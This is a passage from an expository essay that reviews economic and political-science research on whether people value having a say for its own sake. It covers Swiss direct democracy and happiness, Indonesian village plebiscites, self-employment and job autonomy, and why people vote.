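Going from left to right, a citizen gains both better policies and more say, while a foreigner gains only the policies. The two kinds of canton may also differ in other ways that affect satisfaction. If $O$ is the benefit of the policies, $P$ the benefit of participation and $R$ the effect of all other regional differences, then

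$$\text{citizens' gain} = O + P + R, \qquad \text{foreigners' gain} = O + R$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $P$. In the survey, each additional index point was associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the share of completely satisfied citizens and 1.0 point among foreigners, so $P$ is 2.4 points. Frey and Stutzer conclude that about two thirds of citizens' gain comes from the process. Their more cautious reading gives the same estimate of $P$ but attributes the foreigners' 1.0 point entirely to regional differences, so that direct democracy has no effect through policy.

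The subtraction works only if $O$ and $R$ are the same for both groups. Voters, though, choose policies that suit themselves and don't have to consider what foreigners want, for example from schools. Frey and Stutzer point out that foreigners seem to do slightly better in cantons with strong rights, so citizens don't appear to use their votes to exploit them. But foreigners could still gain less from these policies than citizens do, and the subtraction would then count the difference as a benefit of participation.

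The assumption about regional differences is harder to defend. Suppose direct democracy has no effect on happiness, but French-speaking Swiss people tend to give lower answers to questions about life satisfaction. Since French-speaking cantons have weaker rights, reported satisfaction among citizens will rise with the index. But a Portuguese builder in Geneva may answer much as he would in Zurich, because he brought his way of answering with him. Reported satisfaction among foreigners will then rise much less, which is the pattern that Frey and Stutzer attribute to participation.

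Stutzer and Frey's 2000 comparison of citizens and foreigners doesn't adjust for language. In 2003, they used language as a stand-in for culture and again found a larger gain in life satisfaction from participation than from policy. Adjusting for language accounts for culture only if the estimated effect of language can differ between citizens and foreigners.

The comparison is also imprecise, because only 743 of the respondents were foreigners. When Frey and Stutzer tested directly whether the index mattered less for foreigners than for citizens, the result fell just short of even the 10% significance level (a t-value of 1.70, against a threshold of 1.81). So chance could plausibly explain the gap, even if all the assumptions hold.

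### The language border

Frey and Stutzer checked whether language could explain their main result. Controlling for language barely changed the coefficient on the index, which went from 0.082 to 0.080. People in French-speaking cantons were less satisfied than those in German-speaking ones, but most of this difference disappeared when the analysis included the index. Frey and Stutzer interpret this to mean that French speakers are less satisfied largely because they have weaker rights. The association also held when they left out each canton in turn, adjusted for cantonal income and taxes, or tested the four parts of the index separately.

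In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) reached the opposite conclusion with newer data, finding no robust relation between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for language. Justina Fischer, one of the four economists, had presented an earlier version of the analysis in her dissertation.

Fischer (2005), in *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*, used a panel of 3,301 people interviewed in 2000, 2001 and 2002. Before adjusting for language, she too found that people in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied, with a coefficient of 0.049. The coefficient fell to 0.019 when she adjusted for the canton's language and to −0.009 when she adjusted for the family's language instead, and neither was distinguishable from zero. When she included both, the family's language mattered more than the canton's. This suggests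 that people carry these differences with them, which fits the worry about the Portuguese builder.

Fischer then reanalysed the 1992 survey, treating income differently and adding a measure of health. Adjusting for the canton's language reduced the coefficient from 0.080 to 0.050, which was still significant, while adjusting for the local community's language reduced it to 0.042, which was not. The survey had deliberately included extra elderly and poor people. Frey and Stutzer gave these people less weight. When Fischer removed the extra interviews instead, the association was not significant at the usual 5% level with either language adjustment.

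Everyone in a canton has the same rights, so interviewing more people wouldn't settle the question. For this purpose, the 6,134 respondents amount to something closer to 26 observations, one per canton. Frey and Stutzer allowed for this, which cut the t-value of their main result from 5.1 to 3.1.

The language border limits comparisons between cantons even further. In 1992 every German-speaking canton scored at least 3.40 on the index, and every French- or Italian-speaking canton scored at most 3.71. Only German-speaking St Gallen and Bern and French-speaking Valais and Jura fall in the overlap. Fischer calculates that 61% of the variation in rights is between the language groups. An analyst who ignores language may mistake a cultural difference for an effect of referendums, but adjusting for it leaves only the differences within each language group, such as that between Bern and Basel-Landschaft.

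Fischer's result is therefore weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. With the canton's language included, the 95% confidence interval around her estimate of 0.019 runs from about −0.035 to 0.073, so the true figure could be larger than the 0.049 she started with. With the family's language included, the upper end is about 0.04. Both intervals should be wider, because her method for the panel couldn't account for similarities among people in the same canton. The language differences also vary between datasets. Italian speakers were more satisfied than German speakers in the 1992 survey and less satisfied in the later panel.

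Comparing people within a single language group avoids the language border. Fischer found no relation between direct democracy and life satisfaction in the panel's German-speaking cantons, and a significant positive one in the French-speaking cantons. But only six cantons are French-speaking, and the relation mostly disappeared when she grouped people by family language instead.

A better test would track life satisfaction in a canton as its rights change. At the end of 1998, Zurich stopped holding automatic votes on large spending items and began holding them only on demand, which lowered its score from 4.4 to 3.5. But the panel has no life satisfaction data from before 2000.

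### Satisfaction with democracy

If people enjoy having a say in politics, we would expect them to be satisfied with the political system before they are satisfied with life as a whole. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, measured both in a 2006 survey of 5,565 Swiss residents. The two were only weakly correlated across individuals (0.09). Foreigners were less satisfied with their lives than citizens were, but more satisfied with Swiss democracy.

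Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter think this last finding casts doubt on Frey and Stutzer's comparison, since people without a vote were happier with the system. But Frey and Stutzer compared how much each group's satisfaction rises with stronger rights, not which group is more satisfied to begin with.

They also distinguished people's rights from how often people use them. The two can differ a lot. Geneva has the weakest formal rights in the country, yet it was among the three cantons with the most initiatives between 1990 and 2005. The number of cantonal ballots a year is also easier to study, because it is much less correlated with language than the index is (0.19 against 0.82).

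More frequent ballots were associated with somewhat higher satisfaction with democracy. Satisfaction was 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 with twelve ballots a year than with one, which is roughly the full range among cantons. This result is tentative, because the 90% interval clearly excluded zero in only two of the six versions of the analysis. None of the twelve versions that took account of language showed a substantial positive effect of either rights or ballots on life satisfaction.

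In an interview with swissinfo.ch, Stadelmann-Steffen said that the effect on happiness disappears once the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy, and that this makes sense because politics plays a secondary role in most people's lives. Her point about politics is persuasive, but the published figures don't support her claim about the effect. When she and Vatter analysed life satisfaction and satisfaction with democracy together without adjusting for language, stronger rights were still associated with higher life satisfaction, with a coefficient of 0.091 and an interval well above zero. The coefficient fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 only when they adjusted for language. Their study therefore has the same problem as Fischer's.

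The weak result for ballots does not rule out procedural utility, since people may value a right to vote that they seldom use. If they do, formal rights are the better measure, but analysts can hardly separate the effect of those rights from that of language.

### Other countries

Democracy varies far more between countries than between cantons, so comparing countries should make any effect on happiness easier to see. Fischer describes two studies of about 40 countries, by Schyns in 1998 and Veenhoven in 2000, in which people in freer countries were happier. The relation became insignificant after an adjustment for national income. Democracy may help to make countries rich, and the adjustment would then remove that benefit, but the benefit is instrumental. The adjustment should leave any value people place on democracy apart from prosperity, and the two studies couldn't detect it. They could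 easily have missed a modest effect, though, because they compared so few countries that differ in so many ways.

Research on American states has focused more on attitudes to politics than on life satisfaction. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter cite studies in which frequent use of initiatives was associated with higher turnout and a stronger sense that citizens can influence government, though Dyck and Lascher disputed the second finding in 2009. People who feel they can influence government are also not necessarily more satisfied with their lives.

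### A randomized trial in Indonesia

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) avoided the problem of culture by randomly assigning political procedures to 49 villages that were applying for money from a national development programme. Each village had to propose two projects, such as a road or an irrigation system, one on behalf of everyone and one chosen by women. In 32 villages, representatives chose the projects at meetings, as usual. In the other 17, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. Villagers drew up the list of options the same way under both procedures.

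About 48 people attended a typical meeting, while an average of 807 voted in each plebiscite, or 79% of those eligible. People in the plebiscite villages were substantially more satisfied with the programme, thought the choice of project was fairer and were more willing to contribute labour or materials.

The vote didn't change the type of general project that villages chose, but satisfaction with it still rose. The women's projects did change somewhat, moving to poorer parts of the village. But the rise in satisfaction persisted when Olken adjusted for the chosen project's features and for how well it matched each respondent's own preferences.

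Olken finished his survey before the programme decided which proposals to fund, so nobody had a new road yet. The programme later funded only 12 of the 49 general projects. Villagers might have been pleased because they thought a popular vote would improve their chances of getting the money, but Olken heard almost no discussion of the funding stage during his fieldwork, which makes this less likely. He also considered whether village leaders had compensated people who lost out. He found one apparent case, but no sign of compensation in the data as a whole.

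The trial gives much stronger evidence than the Swiss surveys that a procedure can please people apart from its results, but it is less clear why this one did. With 807 people voting, each had almost no control over the outcome. Villagers may have taken the ballot as a sign that their opinions counted, as Lind and Tyler would expect. They may also have been glad that the local elite wasn't deciding for them. Until 1998, village heads had almost complete control over village spending, and villagers who remembered this had reason to be wary of meetings full of officials. If this second explanation is right, an impartial outsider might have satisfied them just as well as a vote, which is close to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view. The trial didn't test this, because it had no villages where an outsider made the choice.

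Olken also asked villagers about their satisfaction with a development programme shortly after the vote, not their satisfaction with life. His result therefore resembles the tentative Swiss finding that frequent ballots are associated with a better opinion of democracy. Villagers could prefer the plebiscite, and be right to think it fairer, without being more satisfied with their lives.

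## Self-employment, job control and well-being

Someone who leaves a job to work for herself gains far more control than a villager gains from one vote on a local project. She decides when to work, which customers to accept and how to do the work. Around 10% of working people in Western countries are self-employed, so household surveys include enough of them to compare with employees.

Benz and Frey (2004), in *Being independent raises happiness at work*, found that the self-employed were more satisfied with their jobs than employees in all three countries studied in detail. In West Germany, the self-employed averaged 7.45 on a scale from 0 to 10, and employees averaged 7.24. The gap was 0.41 points in Switzerland, and 0.21 in Britain on a narrower scale from 1 to 7. The differences are modest, but most of each gap remained after Benz and Frey adjusted for income, working hours, occupation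 and industry.

Cheerful people may be more likely to start businesses, so Benz and Frey also followed the same people over time. West Germans who became self-employed and stayed that way gained about 0.4 points in satisfaction, compared with 0.14 for employees who moved to a new firm. People who gave up self-employment also became slightly more satisfied, though this could be due to chance. People seem to move towards whichever arrangement suits them, so we can't use the gains of those who chose self-employment to predict what would happen to a randomly chosen employee.

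East Germany offers a partial answer, because its socialist government had severely restricted self-employment. After the Berlin Wall fell, the self-employed share of the workforce rose from 2.1% in 1989 to over 7% by 1993. People who had just become self-employed in 1990 were about 1.5 points more satisfied with their work than employees, even after adjusting for how satisfied they remembered being with life in 1985. The difference is very large, but the published figures imply that it is based on only about two dozen people. These people also chose to become self-employed, and did so at an unusually hopeful time.

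### How much of the gap is independence

Benz and Frey used a 1997 survey of 23 countries to find out why the self-employed are more satisfied. Workers rated how far various statements applied to their jobs, including "I can work independently". If one of these ratings explains the gap in satisfaction, the estimated effect of self-employment should fall towards zero once the analysis controls for it.

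| Region | Effect of self-employment | After adding independence | After adding interesting work | After adding high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| North America | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Benz and Frey conclude that independence fully explains the gap in these regions. It explains less of the gap elsewhere. In Japan, for example, the effect fell only from 0.38 to 0.27.

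The table is also consistent with other explanations. In North America, interesting work accounts for the gap as well as independence does, and in Eastern Europe a good income accounts for more than half of it. Benz and Frey reply that interest and independence go together because the self-employed can pick the tasks they like. That is plausible, but it gives independence instrumental value, as a means to more interesting work.

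Hanglberger and Merz (2015), in *Does self-employment really raise job satisfaction?*, also question the use of one subjective rating to explain another, because people who like their jobs may rate everything about them more highly. Benz and Frey had anticipated this objection. They argue that if general contentment were responsible, every rating should help to explain the gap, yet ratings of job security and usefulness to society explain almost none of it. This is a good reply, but employees who can work independently also tend to have senior jobs, with more respect and better colleagues. The analysis didn't adjust for occupation, so some of the effect attributed to independence may come from those advantages.

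In a separate study of employees in 31 European countries, Hanglberger used objective measures of autonomy instead of subjective ratings. Employees with more autonomy were more satisfied in Britain, Ireland, Scandinavia and continental Western Europe, but he found no effect in Southern Europe, Eastern Europe or Turkey. This is surprising if autonomy is a universal need, as Deci and Ryan believe.

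### What lower earnings imply

The self-employed often seem to give up income for independence. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, estimated that Americans who had been in business for ten years earned 35% less at the median than they would have as employees. Their earnings started lower and grew more slowly. The gap was similar across industries and on three different measures of earnings, and Hamilton found that it wasn't explained by less able employees moving into self-employment. The estimate may even understate the gap, since the employees' earnings exclude fringe benefits.

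Economists infer the value of independence from the pay that people turn down. If $w_e$ is a person's pay as an employee, $w_s$ her pay when self-employed and $a$ the value she places on everything else that self-employment offers, she will work for herself only if

$$w_s + a \ge w_e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \ge w_e - w_s$$

Suppose Mara earns €40,000 at the hospital and could earn €26,000 as a freelance nurse, which is 35% less. If she leaves anyway, $a$, the value she places on the non-pay advantages of freelancing, must be at least €14,000 a year. This pay cut is much larger than the control premiums of 5% to 17% found in the laboratory, but $a$ includes shorter journeys, better hours and more pleasant patients as well as $d$, the value of deciding for herself. The €14,000 minimum also holds only if both pay figures are right and Mara knows them.

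Self-employed people can hide income more easily than employees can. According to a Hoover Institution essay, American businesses reported $3 trillion in net income to the tax authorities for 2019, and government statisticians added $1.1 trillion for misreporting. If the self-employed hid income in that proportion, someone who reported €26,000 would actually earn about €35,500, and the 35% gap would shrink to 11%. Hamilton allowed for under-reporting and still found a gap, and people may be more honest with interviewers than with the tax office. Still, the estimated value of independence depends heavily on income that is hard to observe.

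A median also leaves out the chance of getting rich. Suppose nine out of ten freelancers earn €26,000 and the tenth builds an agency and earns €180,000. The average is €41,400, slightly more than Mara's salary. If she didn't mind risk, she might go freelance for the money alone, even though she would probably end up poorer.

In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026) used recent tax data and found that self-employed Americans had significantly higher average incomes than similar employees, and that their incomes grew faster. They conclude that non-monetary motives play only a limited role in decisions to become self-employed. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment*, they aimed to follow the typical dollar earned in self-employment rather than the typical self-employed person. In the example above, the agency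 owner is one freelancer in ten but earns 43% of the money, so she affects the result far more than any of the other nine. Bhandari and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with Hamilton's, and with most of the other nine valuing their independence highly.

Most new business owners don't seem to be hoping to get rich. In one American survey, over 50% gave a non-monetary benefit, such as flexible hours or being their own boss, as a primary reason for starting, while only 34% said they were doing it to generate income. Most didn't want their business to grow, and the median owner wanted at most a few employees. But someone who wants flexible hours doesn't necessarily value control for its own sake. A plumber, for example, may want them so that he can collect his children from school.

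For some people, the salary they give up is also lower than the comparison suggests. 80,000 Hours' *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs* (2016) describes research that separates self-employed people with incorporated businesses from those without. The incorporated group had done well as employees and earned substantially more after the switch, while the unincorporated group had been poorly paid as employees. If Mara's only alternative were a job at €27,000, working for herself at €26,000 would show that she valued the change at €1,000, not €14,000. Hamilton's finding on ability is evidence that lower alternative salaries don't explain the whole gap, but this explanation may apply to many individuals.

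People may also overestimate what they will earn. Hanglberger and Merz suggest unrealistic expectations as one reason for entering self-employment. If Mara expected €45,000 and got €26,000, we can't tell from her decision to leave the hospital how much she values independence. Even someone with realistic expectations might try self-employment if she could return to her old job. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, found that moves between self-employment and paid work are common, and that people seem to use them to learn what they can earn. Both explanations fit the early years better than the tenth, when Mara would know her earnings. If she still hadn't returned by then, either she valued the independence or the hospital would no longer pay her what it once did.

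Even if the whole earnings gap is real, it shows only what independence is worth to people who chose it. Benz and Frey report that independence is about as closely related to job satisfaction among employees as among the self-employed, so the two groups may have similar tastes. But employees could enjoy independence just as much and still be unwilling to give up a third of their pay for it.

### Gains that fade

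Benz and Frey compared people's average satisfaction before and after they became self-employed. This comparison can mislead if people switch after an unusually bad year, or if the gain wears off. Hanglberger and Merz tested both possibilities with German data from 1984 to 2009, covering 6,488 people. A simple before-and-after comparison showed a gain of 0.59 points on the 0-to-10 scale. They then estimated satisfaction separately for each year around the switch.

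Satisfaction was about 1.1 points below its usual level in the year before any change of job, including a move from one employer to another. It rose above that level in the first year afterwards. Once Hanglberger and Merz accounted for this pattern, the average effect of self-employment fell to 0.20 points and was not statistically significant. The newly self-employed still gained about 0.5 to 0.7 points more than other job changers for the first three years. From the fifth year on, the estimated difference was 0.27 points and no longer significant.

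Hanglberger and Merz conclude that any procedural utility from self-employment doesn't last, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish that. The sample had only 111 observations of people in their first year of self-employment. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run effect runs from about −0.2 to 0.7 points, which includes both zero and the 0.59 points from the simple comparison.

Even a complete return to the old score wouldn't prove that people no longer valued independence, since they might still be miserable without it. To find out, researchers would need to study people who lost their independence against their will, but most of Benz and Frey's returning employees chose or accepted the change.

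### Control and health among employees

Employees also differ in how much control they have over their work. In 1979 the American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that a demanding job does the most harm when the worker has little say over how to meet the demands. A surgeon and a nurse may be equally busy, but the surgeon can decide what to do next, while the nurse has to answer patients' calls as they come. Karasek called the combination of high demands and low control "job strain". His measure of control also includes how much a job uses a person's skills, so a worker can score low either because the work is monotonous or because someone else gives the orders.

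The best-known evidence comes from Whitehall II, a study that has followed about 10,000 British civil servants since the 1980s. Those with little control over their work were more likely to develop heart disease over the following years, whether they rated their own control or personnel managers rated it for them. The link therefore can't be due only to gloomy people reporting less control.

Critics argue that social position may explain the link between job control and health. Junior clerks have less control than senior officials, but they also earn less and are more likely to smoke and to have grown up poor. Researchers can adjust for these differences, though never perfectly. In 2012 Kivimäki and colleagues combined data on almost 200,000 European workers and found that those with job strain had a 23% higher risk of heart disease. The association was weaker in unpublished data than in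 published studies, which suggests that earlier research had exaggerated it.

Even if low control does damage the heart, that wouldn't show that people value control for its own sake. A civil servant might hate making decisions and still live longer because she makes them. Anyone trying to maximize her welfare should count those extra years, but a willingness-to-pay experiment would reflect their value only if she knew about the benefit.

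Random assignment rules out social position as an explanation. In a trial at an American technology company, Moen, Kelly and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups of employees more say over when and where they worked. A year later, these employees reported less burnout and more job satisfaction than the others. But the company had also trained their managers to be more supportive of employees' lives outside work, which may partly explain the benefit.

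### What applicants would give up to control their hours

Comparing wages is a poor way to find out what employees would pay for control. American workers who can vary their start and finish times earn about 6% more than similar workers who can't, probably because employers give their most valued workers both more money and more freedom, not because people demand extra pay to accept flexibility. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, therefore ran an experiment while hiring for a real call centre.

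About 7,000 applicants in 68 American metropolitan areas took part. In the main comparisons, each said which of two versions of a job they would prefer. One was an office job from nine to five, Monday to Friday. The other changed the arrangement, for example by letting the worker set the schedule, and the pay for the two differed by up to $5 an hour. Applicants knew their answers wouldn't affect whether they were hired. About a quarter weren't reading carefully, judging by how many picked a job that was plainly worse or marked as unavailable, and Mas and Pallais corrected for this.

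In Mas and Pallais's study, the average applicant would give up only $0.48 an hour, or about 3% of pay, to set their own schedule, and around 60% wouldn't give up anything. On average, applicants placed a slightly negative value on choosing how many hours to work. To understand why, Mas and Pallais gave the same choice to a separate group of online workers, some of whom preferred fixed hours because they doubted they could make themselves work enough without them. The average applicant would give up more, 8% of pay, for the option to work from home.

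Applicants strongly disliked a job in which the employer set their hours a week in advance, possibly including evenings and weekends. On average, they would give up 20% of pay to avoid it, and almost 40% would refuse it even if it paid 25% more than the nine-to-five job. Further comparisons suggest that they objected to the hours themselves rather than to the employer's control over them. Applicants disliked an irregular schedule just as much when it stayed the same every week. They would also give up 19% of pay to avoid a fixed Thursday-to-Monday schedule, in which the employer had no discretion.

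That leaves about 1% of pay that applicants would give up to keep the employer from deciding their schedule. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be around 10%. An employer free to set the schedule also might not have assigned every weekend, in which case applicants must have disliked something else about the job. Still, most of the 20% seems to be what people would give up to have their evenings and weekends free. Mara may likewise care much more about avoiding the late shift on Saturday than about who fills in the roster. A survey of 1,950 people designed to represent the American population gave very similar results.

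A quarter of applicants would give up at least 10% of their pay to set their own schedule, far more than the average applicant would. If the self-employed come mainly from this group, many of them could be accepting lower earnings for independence, even though the typical employee would pay almost nothing for it. The call centre experiment can't show how much more they would pay for the other benefits of self-employment, because every job it offered had a boss.

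## Why people vote when one vote almost never decides

One person's vote almost never changes the result of a national election. If people wanted a say only for the influence it brings, few would spend an hour at a polling station, but millions do.

The economist Anthony Downs described the problem in 1957. In a passage that OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes, he writes that a citizen "realizes that his vote has almost no chance of influencing the outcome". In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for whatever people get from voting itself. The return from voting is then

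$$R = qB - C + D$$

where $q$ is the chance that one vote decides the election, $B$ is what the voter gains if her side wins, $C$ is the cost of voting and $D$ is the value of voting apart from the result. She votes if $R$ is above zero. The sum has the same form as Freundt and colleagues' formula for choices, with $qB$ as the outcome benefit, $C$ as the price and $D$ in the place of $d$. But $D$ is a looser term. It covers anything except the result that gets people to the polls, including worry about what the neighbours will think.

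### How small the chance is

A vote for an American president can decide the election only if the voter's state is tied and the national result depends on that state. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated both probabilities from polls a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the outcome. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

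Suppose an American expects to be $10,000 better off if her candidate wins, and voting takes an hour that she values at $20. At the average chance of casting the deciding vote, 1 in 60 million, her expected gain $qB$ is about a sixtieth of a cent. In New Mexico, where the chance is higher, it is a tenth of a cent. If she cares only about her own finances, she will vote only if $D$, the value she gets from voting itself, is at least almost $20.

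Some theoretical models give even lower chances, such as the 1 in 8 billion that Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, cite for large elections. The philosopher Toby Ord proved that the chance can't be that low in a simple majority election whose result is in real doubt. His result, which Gelman (2024) presents in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. If a million people vote and the underdog has a 20% chance of winning, the underdog wins in about 500,000 of the possible counts, so those counts have an average probability of 0.2 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 2.5 million. A tie is at the edge of that range, closest to the peak, so it must be at least as likely as the average. The bound is useless where the underdog has no real chance. In California,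 for example, no more than about 20 million people vote, but Gelman notes that a tie there is far less likely than 1 in 20 million.

### Voting for the sake of other people

A 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election may be worth an hour if the benefit is large enough, and an election affects everyone in the country. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, argue that this wide effect makes voting rational for a typical person who cares even a little about others. Suppose the American voter thinks her candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, and she values a dollar for a stranger as much as a cent for herself. Then $B$ is 300 million × $100 × 0.01, or $300 million. With the average chance of deciding the election, $qB$ is $5, less than her $20 cost. In New Mexico it is $30, so she should vote there even if $D$ is zero.

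The size of the electorate matters little in this model, because in a larger country each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. Turnout also partly corrects itself. If many people stay at home, each remaining vote is more likely to decide the result, so voting becomes worthwhile for more people.

This account doesn't assume that people value voice for its own sake. The voter wants a better government for other people, and would be just as pleased if her side won without her vote. But the account also implies that many people shouldn't bother to vote. In an essay on the article, Gelman told readers in Ohio and Florida that voting was rational, and readers in Utah, Wyoming and Massachusetts that it might not be worth their time, apart from close local races and a small chance of affecting the national popular vote. Many people in safe states vote for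 president anyway. Gelman says he doesn't think economic rationality is why people vote, and his argument is better read as a defence of voting than as an explanation of it.

### Cheering for a side

The best-known account of $D$ among philosophers and economists is expressive voting. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, who developed it in a 1993 book, describe the expressive side of voting as something people do for its own sake. Brennan and James Buchanan had earlier compared voters to sports fans, who cheer without expecting the noise to win the match. If this account is right, people value voice whether or not anyone acts on it.

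In French presidential elections, voters in some overseas territories voted after the media had published exit polls from mainland France, so they could already know who had won. Tyran and Wagner report that this information reduced turnout there by about 11%, but many people voted anyway. Tyran and Wagner call the remaining votes purely expressive because they could no longer affect the outcome. That is a little too strong, since some voters may not have seen or trusted the exit polls, and others may have voted out of duty or habit. Still, most of the turnout evidently didn't depend on uncertainty about who would win.

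Laboratory experiments test a different prediction, that people will vote for what sounds good when their vote is unlikely to count. The economist Gordon Tullock illustrated this in 1971 with a person who would never give $100 to charity but might vote for a $100 tax that goes to charity. If her vote has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, voting for the tax costs her only $1 on average, which she may be willing to pay to feel generous.

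Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) had 104 participants choose between an option that paid the voters more and one that was fairer and produced more money overall. Participants could abstain or pay a small fee to vote. The experimenters picked one potential voter at random and carried out that person's choice, which let them vary the chance of deciding the outcome from 9% to 100%. As the chance fell, participants voted more often for the fair option, as Brennan and Lomasky would predict. But selfish votes fell by more than fair votes rose, so turnout dropped. Many people with little chance of deciding the outcome evidently preferred saving the fee to expressing an ethical view.

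In Tyran's 2004 experiment, 220 students each had about $10 and voted in groups on whether to donate the money to charity. Students who thought their vote wouldn't matter were no more likely to approve the donation than those who thought it would. Students in general were more likely to approve it if they expected others to, so they may have wanted to be on the winning side.

Of the nine experiments that Tyran and Wagner count, two clearly support the prediction, three support it weakly and four don't support it. This weakens the theory that people trade principle against cost more than it weakens the idea that voting is expressive. A person who votes for the charity whatever the odds that her vote will decide the outcome may be expressing herself every time, or she may just as easily be an altruist who wants the charity to have the money. We can't tell which from these experiments, and most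 of them measure how people vote rather than whether they would miss having a vote.

### Duty and the neighbours

Other people vote because they think they ought to. A dutiful voter's $D$ may be large even if she doesn't enjoy having a say or care much who wins.

People find it easier to act on a duty to vote when others can see whether they did. In the United States, the ballot is secret, but the record of who voted is public. In an experiment published in 2008, Gerber, Green and Larimer mailed households their own and their neighbours' voting records and said they would send an update after the next election. Turnout rose, although the letters didn't change the candidates or make any vote more likely to decide the election.

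DellaVigna and colleagues (2017) tried to measure in money how much people value being able to say they voted. They sent surveyors door to door to ask about turnout, and varied whether a flyer announced the subject beforehand, how much people earned for answering and how much they could gain by lying. People proud of having voted should be glad to answer the door, while those ashamed of having stayed at home should avoid it or want to lie. The researchers concluded that people vote partly because others will ask. Tyran and Wagner think such motives deserve more attention, since it seems odd to queue at a polling station just to express one's identity to oneself. They also cite Swedish surveys in which most people seemed to have several reasons for voting, so these explanations don't exclude each other.

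Social pressure can explain a good deal of turnout even if people don't value having a say. A person's neighbours may approve of her for voting while she finds it a nuisance. One way to tell whether she values the vote itself is to ask how she would feel if a clerk removed her from the register by mistake. If she votes only to avoid blame, she would save time and have a good excuse for not voting. If she votes only from duty, she may be relieved, because nobody has a duty to do what they can't. But if she likes supporting her side, or sees the vote as a sign that she counts as much as anyone else, she would lose something she values.

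### Putting a price on the right to vote

Researchers can offer to buy people's right to vote, though they can't take it away. *Do people care about democracy?* (Güth and Weck-Hannemann, 1997) reports the first experiment in this literature to make such an offer. Participants could sell their right to vote in the German parliamentary election of 16 October 1994, and the pricing method gave them a financial incentive to answer honestly.

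In *Exploring the Value of Voting Rights*, Morton and Tontrup (2011) describe a method of this kind for a later experiment they planned. As in Bartling and colleagues' delegation experiment, a random draw sets the amount on offer, so nobody gains by misstating their price. If Mara, the nurse, would sell her vote for €30 but asks for €50 to look principled, a draw of €40 leaves her with a vote she would rather have sold.

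A price on its own doesn't show why she wants to keep the vote. If $r$ is the value to her of holding the right, whether or not she uses it, then the lowest price she should accept is

$$r + (qB + D - C)$$

if she is going to vote, and just $r$ if she isn't. A voter's price mixes the value of the right with everything that gets her to the polls. A non-voter's price doesn't, so non-voters who refuse to sell are the most informative people in these experiments.

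Quite a few people seem to value the right to vote even when they don't use it. Tontrup and Morton (2015), in *The Value of the Right to Vote*, offered people money for their voting rights before a real election, and significantly more of them refused than later voted. If, say, 60 out of 100 people refuse and only 40 vote, at least 20 must have turned down money for a right they then didn't use. Some of them may have kept the option of voting because they meant to use it, and then been too busy. But when $qB$ is close to zero, that option is worth much only to someone who values voting for other reasons.

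Participants were also more willing to take money for staying away from the polls than for giving up the right to vote. Either way their vote would not be counted, so a wish to influence the result can't explain the difference. Nor can the satisfaction of supporting a side or fulfilling a duty to vote, since people who take money to abstain give that up too. But they keep their standing as voters, and Tontrup and Morton call the value of that standing "rights utility". The idea resembles Frey and Stutzer's suggestion that people benefit from political rights all year round.

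The obvious objection is that selling a right feels shameful in a way that taking money to stay at home doesn't. People might refuse to sell because they think votes shouldn't be for sale, just as they might refuse to sell a medal they never look at. They might still hardly notice if they lost the right in some other way. People also tend to ask more for things they own than they would pay to get them, which would raise the price of a vote as it does the price of a mug. And participants who agreed to abstain gave up less than those who sold the right, if they could still change their minds and forgo the money.

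In the second part of the research for *Abstinence is Not Indifference*, Tontrup and Morton paid students at the University of Münster to vote. Only about 20% of students there normally vote for the student parliament, but 95% of those offered payment took part. The 2011 plan for the study capped the payment at €10, so if the researchers kept to it, most of the students who usually don't vote were put off by quite minor inconveniences. However, students who sign up for experiments may be more willing than others to vote when asked, which would exaggerate the increase.

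A surprise quiz after the election showed that the paid students had learned more about it, even though they could have ticked any box and collected the money. This was true even of those who wouldn't have voted without the payment. The students who had valued their voting right more beforehand improved the most. They may have felt that they owed the researchers a conscientious vote in return for the money, but that wouldn't easily explain why the improvement was related to how much they had valued the right.

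### Mistaken hopes of influence

People might also hold on to a vote because they overestimate what it can do. *Why votes have value* (Dittmann, Kübler and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants bid for the right to vote. They all wanted the same outcome, and voting brought no direct benefit, so someone who had correct beliefs and cared only about the outcome should have bid nothing. Participants bid a good deal, and the paper concludes that they did so to influence the result, because they overestimated their chance of deciding it or didn't think about that chance at all. When everyone has the same goal, an extra vote helps only if the others get it wrong, so a participant who overrates her own judgement and expects too many errors from others will pay too much to vote.

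This is a serious problem for any study that infers a love of democracy from high prices alone. For instance, 25% of American voters would sell their vote, for at least $418, according to the University of Turku's *Are votes still for sale?*, which reports a survey experiment from *Still for Sale* (Bahamonde 2022). That price is millions of times the sixtieth of a cent in the example above, but a voter who thinks she has a 1 in 20 chance of deciding something worth $10,000 to her would ask for $500 on purely selfish grounds. The sales in the experiment were also hypothetical, and a real seller might worry about breaking the law or helping a corrupt candidate.

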